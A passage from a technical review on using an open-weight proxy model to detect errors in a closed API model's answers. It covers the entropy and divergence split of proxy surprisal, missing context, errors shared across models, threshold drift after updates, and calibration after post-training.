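| Follow-up questions | About 50 with logprobs, or hundreds without | Short replies, which can run in parallel | The API provider again | Probably hundreds | Errors that resemble those in the training data |
| Proxy scoring | None | One pass of the proxy | Nobody new | None for a plain surprise score | Errors that the proxy gives low probability, including repeated ones |

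Sampling usually sends text only to a company that already has it, but the comparison step can send it to another company. Pawar and colleagues, for instance, used an OpenAI embedding model, so a customer who copied their method with another company's generator would also send the answers to OpenAI.

Several experiments have compared sampling with a proxy model, with mixed results. On GPT-3's long biographies, every sampling method tracked passage accuracy better than LLaMA's probabilities did. Five samples from GPT-4 also ranked its multiple-choice answers better than Llama 2's confidence, used as a proxy, did. Zhao and colleagues found that a proxy's logprobs beat five samples on tool calls, where two closed models nearly always repeated themselves. These results are consistent with sampling working best when answers vary and a proxy being more useful when they don't. For stated confidence,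 Hayes and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, in which their proxy did much better after training on graded answers.

The studies by Bouchard and Chauhan, Li, Chauhan, Pawar and Sam and their colleagues didn't use a proxy to score another model's answers, so they can't show whether ten more calls to a current API model are more useful than one pass of a local model, or how the delays compare when every sample includes long hidden reasoning. The wrong answers that Pawar and colleagues' generators repeated in every sample would make a good test set, because scoring them with a proxy would show how many errors a second model can catch when sampling misses them.

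## What an open-weight proxy cannot recover

A proxy's score depends only on the prompt and answer that the customer gives it. Suppose two API models answer the same prompt with "The bridge opened in 1932". One gave the year a probability of 0.99, and the other gave it 0.30 and happened to sample it. The proxy receives the same text in both cases, so it computes the same score. A larger proxy would compute a different score, but it would still score both answers the same, because one sampled sentence isn't enough to recover the probabilities it was sampled from.

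Several answers to the same question provide some information about the generator's probabilities, because those probabilities affect how much the answers vary. A proxy trained on graded answers can also learn how often a generator gets a certain kind of question wrong. But that error rate is an average over many answers, so the proxy can't use it to distinguish a lucky guess from a known fact when the text is identical.

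### What the proxy's surprise measures

Let p(v) be the generator's probability for an answer v, and q(v) the proxy's. If the generator answers the same question many times, the proxy's average surprise approaches −Σ p(v) ln q(v), where the sum runs over every possible answer. Adding and subtracting ln p(v) splits this into two parts:

−Σ p(v) ln q(v) = −Σ p(v) ln p(v) + Σ p(v) ln (p(v)/q(v))

The first part is the generator's entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models and positive otherwise. The table shows the calculation for a question with two possible answers, 1932 and 1930.

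| Generator's probabilities | Proxy's probabilities | Generator's entropy | Divergence | Proxy's expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.758 | 2.083 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 |

The evenly split proxy gives both the confident generator and the guessing one 0.693 nats. The proxy that favours 1930 makes the confident generator look less certain than the guessing one. A customer sees only the last column and can't tell how much of it is entropy. A single answer gives only one sample of the quantity averaged in that column.

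The proxy's entropy has the same problem, although it did better than the proxy's surprise on GPT-3's biographies. It depends only on the proxy's probabilities, so the evenly split proxy again gives 0.693 for both generators.

A proxy's surprisal can therefore track the generator's uncertainty only if the divergence between the two models is small or stays about the same from one question to the next. That divergence depends on what is in each model's prompt and what each model learned in training.

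### Context missing from the proxy's prompt

The generator may have used text that the customer doesn't have. A company that builds on an API knows its own system prompt, but may not know what instructions the provider adds or which passages the provider's search tool retrieved. Suppose the tool finds a notice that the bridge will reopen on 3 December, and the generator copies the date with a probability of 0.98. A proxy without the notice might give that date a probability of 0.002, a surprise of 6.2 nats, even though the generator was confident and the answer is correct. If the API returns the notice, the customer can add it to the proxy's prompt.

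Hidden reasoning is harder to replace. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state their confidence, distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve the problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether this particular answer is right, given the steps that led to it. A proxy that reads only the question and the answer can't estimate either properly because it lacks those steps.

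Giving the proxy the reasoning, or a summary of it, would create a different problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a plan to compare token probabilities with stated confidence. The plan ran into trouble because a model's reasoning often named its answer before the final answer began, which strongly biased the probability of the final token. A proxy would probably be affected in the same way. Given a summary that ends in 1932, it would assign a high probability to 1932 as the next token, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

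### Facts that the proxy doesn't know

A proxy can also give a true statement a low probability because the fact was rare in its training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) examines the link between rarity and error in RedPajama, a family of open models whose training text is public. The researchers indexed all 1.3 trillion tokens of that text and counted how often phrases from each question and answer appeared in it.

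Questions with common phrases led to slightly fewer hallucinations on two sets of open questions, but phrase counts were a weak signal, with an AUROC of about 0.6. The answer's average logprob predicted errors better than any count. Adding counts to logprobs raised a small decision tree's accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 58.8% to 72.7% on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open gain is less impressive than it looks, because a simple logprob threshold reached 64.2% and results varied widely between random splits of the data.

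The answer counts are more worrying for proxy scoring, because very common answers were often hallucinations that followed a familiar template, while rarer ones tended to name real people, places or works. A proxy could therefore pass false answers and flag true ones, as LLaMA may have done with GPT-3's biographies.

Facts from after the proxy's training are an extreme case. A proxy whose training data ends in 2025 has no information about who won an election in 2026, and the problem grows if the customer keeps the same proxy while the provider updates the API model. Direct measurements are scarce. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) reports that small open-weight models hallucinated in 79.6% of answers about events in 2020 and 82.3% of those about 2022. The difference is small, and both years fall before the models' training cut-offs, so the result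 is weak evidence about newer events.

### Mistakes that both models make

If both models learned the same false date, the proxy will give it a high probability and the check will pass it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models judge the same statements. If they accept shares a and b of the false ones, the share that both accept is

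ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of the false statements. If ρ is 0.3, that rises to about 2.5%, so disagreement exposes only half of the better model's errors. At the maximum of 5%, it exposes none.

In a test of 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets, disagreement measured with classifiers on the models' activations exposed about 40% of the better model's errors on average. The models judged fixed statements rather than each other's writing, so the figure could differ for teacher-forced scoring.

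Larger surveys also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them.

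There is less evidence on the pairing that matters here, a closed API model with an open-weight one. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tests everyday calculations, reports a correlation of 0.65 between which questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 got right and which the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 did, the highest of any pair among five models. In the 2023 experiment, the correlation for GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B was 0.39, though the questions were very different.

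*HalluScore* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. GPT-5's hallucinations overlapped with those of most other models by less than 35% in many cases, compared with 61.6% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. But GPT-5 also hallucinated on fewer questions, which limits the overlap if the percentage is taken over all questions that either model hallucinated on. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that a proxy would catch most of GPT-5's errors.

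### Choosing a proxy with different mistakes

Choosing a proxy from a different developer seems to bring little benefit. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest depends on how often each model is wrong. A more accurate proxy from the same family could therefore be the better choice.

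Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for differences in how models write by measuring how much better two models' responses to the same open-ended prompt compress together than apart. They removed the effects of length and character frequencies so that what remained reflected shared structure. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often, with an average partial correlation of −0.22. They also corrected for tempting wrong answers by checking how often other models chose them.

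In Tieman and Markou's tests of majority voting, groups of five models chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. A customer could use the diversity measure to pick a proxy, because it needs only text from the API model. However, a proxy that structures its answers differently may also penalise correct answers for their wording, a drawback that voting doesn't have.

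Adding proxies brings diminishing returns. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models used as judges, equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar limit with 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. A proxy might still flag some of these failures, because the models may have given different wrong answers, and a proxy that can't solve a problem may still assign a low probability to a particular wrong answer. Some of the 17 failures could also be due to errors in the answer key.

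Customers can detect some shared errors without graded answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "The bridge opened before 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931 or later". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check can't detect the error. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their text answers were false, but the check could prove an error in only 2% to 11%.

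### Thresholds after an API update

The proxy on the customer's machine doesn't change when the provider updates the API model, so an identical answer keeps the same score. But the updated model will write different answers and make different errors. Suppose a threshold flags 100 out of 1,000 answers, and 40 of the flagged answers are wrong. An update then makes the API model more accurate but changes its phrasing, and the same threshold flags 200 out of 1,000, of which 25 are wrong. The share of warnings that are justified falls from 40% to 12.5%. The customer will notice that the number of warnings has doubled, but has to grade some answers to learn that most of the new warnings are false alarms.

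No published study seems to have tracked a proxy's threshold through such an update. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the generator or task. Rathmayr and colleagues trained a detector on six generators, and at the same cut-off its F1 score was much lower on the two GPT models than overall. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false statements that two models both accept, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to between 0.64 and 0.66 on new ones. They had already adjusted the models' cut-offs for the new data, so moving a threshold may not be enough for a trained detector. A plain surprise score has no training that can become outdated, but its threshold can still become unsuitable.

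The one-token test needs logprobs. Without them, a customer could send a fixed set of questions every week and track the average surprisal of the replies under the proxy. A sudden shift would be a reason to grade new answers, but it wouldn't show whether the generator had become less certain or had only changed its style, because either could raise the surprisal.

### What the original logprobs wouldn't fix

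Access to the generator's own logprobs would remove the divergence, but it wouldn't expose confident errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which 53 graduate-course participants each sampled GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. On GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results, which implies a high probability for that option. That option was wrong in 48% of those cases.

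The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often (62% of results) and was wrong in 36% of those cases. The larger model was more consistent, but the two were about equally accurate overall. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. GPQA is deliberately hard and these models didn't use built-in reasoning, so current models should make fewer such errors on ordinary questions. GPT and Claude models also made some of the same confident errors, and a proxy might well make them too.

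Even the original model's logprobs would split its confidence in an answer among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". A proxy's logprobs have the same problem, and they also depend on which wordings the proxy tends to use.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) instead measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the most common meaning. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. The paper's explanation is that a base model with 70% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time could predict its training text better by lowering that confidence. Training should therefore correct the mismatch, as long as the model can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. That is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet done, and calibration did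 break down when models reasoned step by step. It also broke down in models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses.

### Calibration after post-training

Nearly all API models have gone through post-training, which teaches a base model to follow instructions and can make its probabilities less trustworthy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported an early example on a subset of MMLU, where the base model's probability for each option closely matched how often that option was right, but the match was much worse after post-training.

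In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five developers. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question. This is worse than ordinary overconfidence, because it leaves little variation for ranking the answers, and a low calibration error can hide it.

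Reasoning models varied by developer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning, and their probabilities became concentrated on it. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) found heavy overconfidence in Qwen3 too, so the pattern probably also depends on the task and model size. They trained three small Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning and, separately, directly on the correct option. For the 8B model on CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.5% to 83.8% but reduced calibration error only from 0.168 to 0.148. Training directly on the correct option gave 81.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.060.

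Their explanation is that the final token only copies a decision already made in the reasoning. Different training can help. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), models learned to state their confidence after reasoning and earned a reward for being well calibrated as well as correct. This improved calibration without a significant loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

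When models reason before answering, agreement between several sampled answers seems to be better calibrated than token probability. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Without reasoning, token probability was the best-calibrated of three measures in 13 of 16 settings. With reasoning, agreement between samples was best in 13 of 16. Müller and colleagues also found agreement on the final answer to be well calibrated, which appears to conflict with the breakdown in calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues saw in similar models. This may be partly because the two papers use different measures of success. One of Müller and colleagues' main measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when a model is consistently overconfident.

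### When an independent model does better

Most customers want to find errors and don't need to know how certain the generator was. Divergence between the two models can help them find those errors. Suppose the generator gives a wrong date a probability of 0.99 and the proxy gives it 0.02. The generator's surprisal is 0.01 nats, which would pass any check based on surprisal, while the proxy's is 3.9 nats.

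Gorbett and Jana found this pattern when they sorted answers by which of the two models was right. In one MMLU pair, the proxy's average perplexity was about nine times as high when only the generator was wrong as in the other cases, while the generator's entropy hardly changed. In a TriviaQA pair, perplexity rose 18-fold and entropy 1.6-fold. On arithmetic, the increases were about 3-fold and 1.4-fold. A few extreme values can dominate an average perplexity, so these ratios overstate how cleanly the cases separate. Still, they explain how a proxy could beat the generator's own scores on MMLU.

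The advantage depends on the proxy being right where the generator is wrong. On TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.78 when the proxy was much more accurate than the generator and 0.59 when the two were close in accuracy. A small proxy will rarely be more accurate than a frontier model overall, but it can be in a narrow field if the customer has trained it on specialist material, or on a single question if its prompt contains a reliable document that the generator didn't have. The proxy also needs any context that makes the answer correct, and there should be few ways to word the answer. A short answer about a company's own products, checked against the current catalogue, meets these conditions much better than a frontier model's long solution to a research problem.

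Even when both models accept a false statement, the proxy's activations may help detect the error. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, a detector trained on one model's activations found shared errors just as well as one trained on both models' activations, so a customer wouldn't need access to the generator's. Among the 10% of jointly accepted statements that the two-model detector ranked most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of statements picked at random. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones did even better, with an AUROC of 0.90. These results come from the datasets the detectors were trained on, and a customer would need graded examples of any new kind of question to expect similar results.
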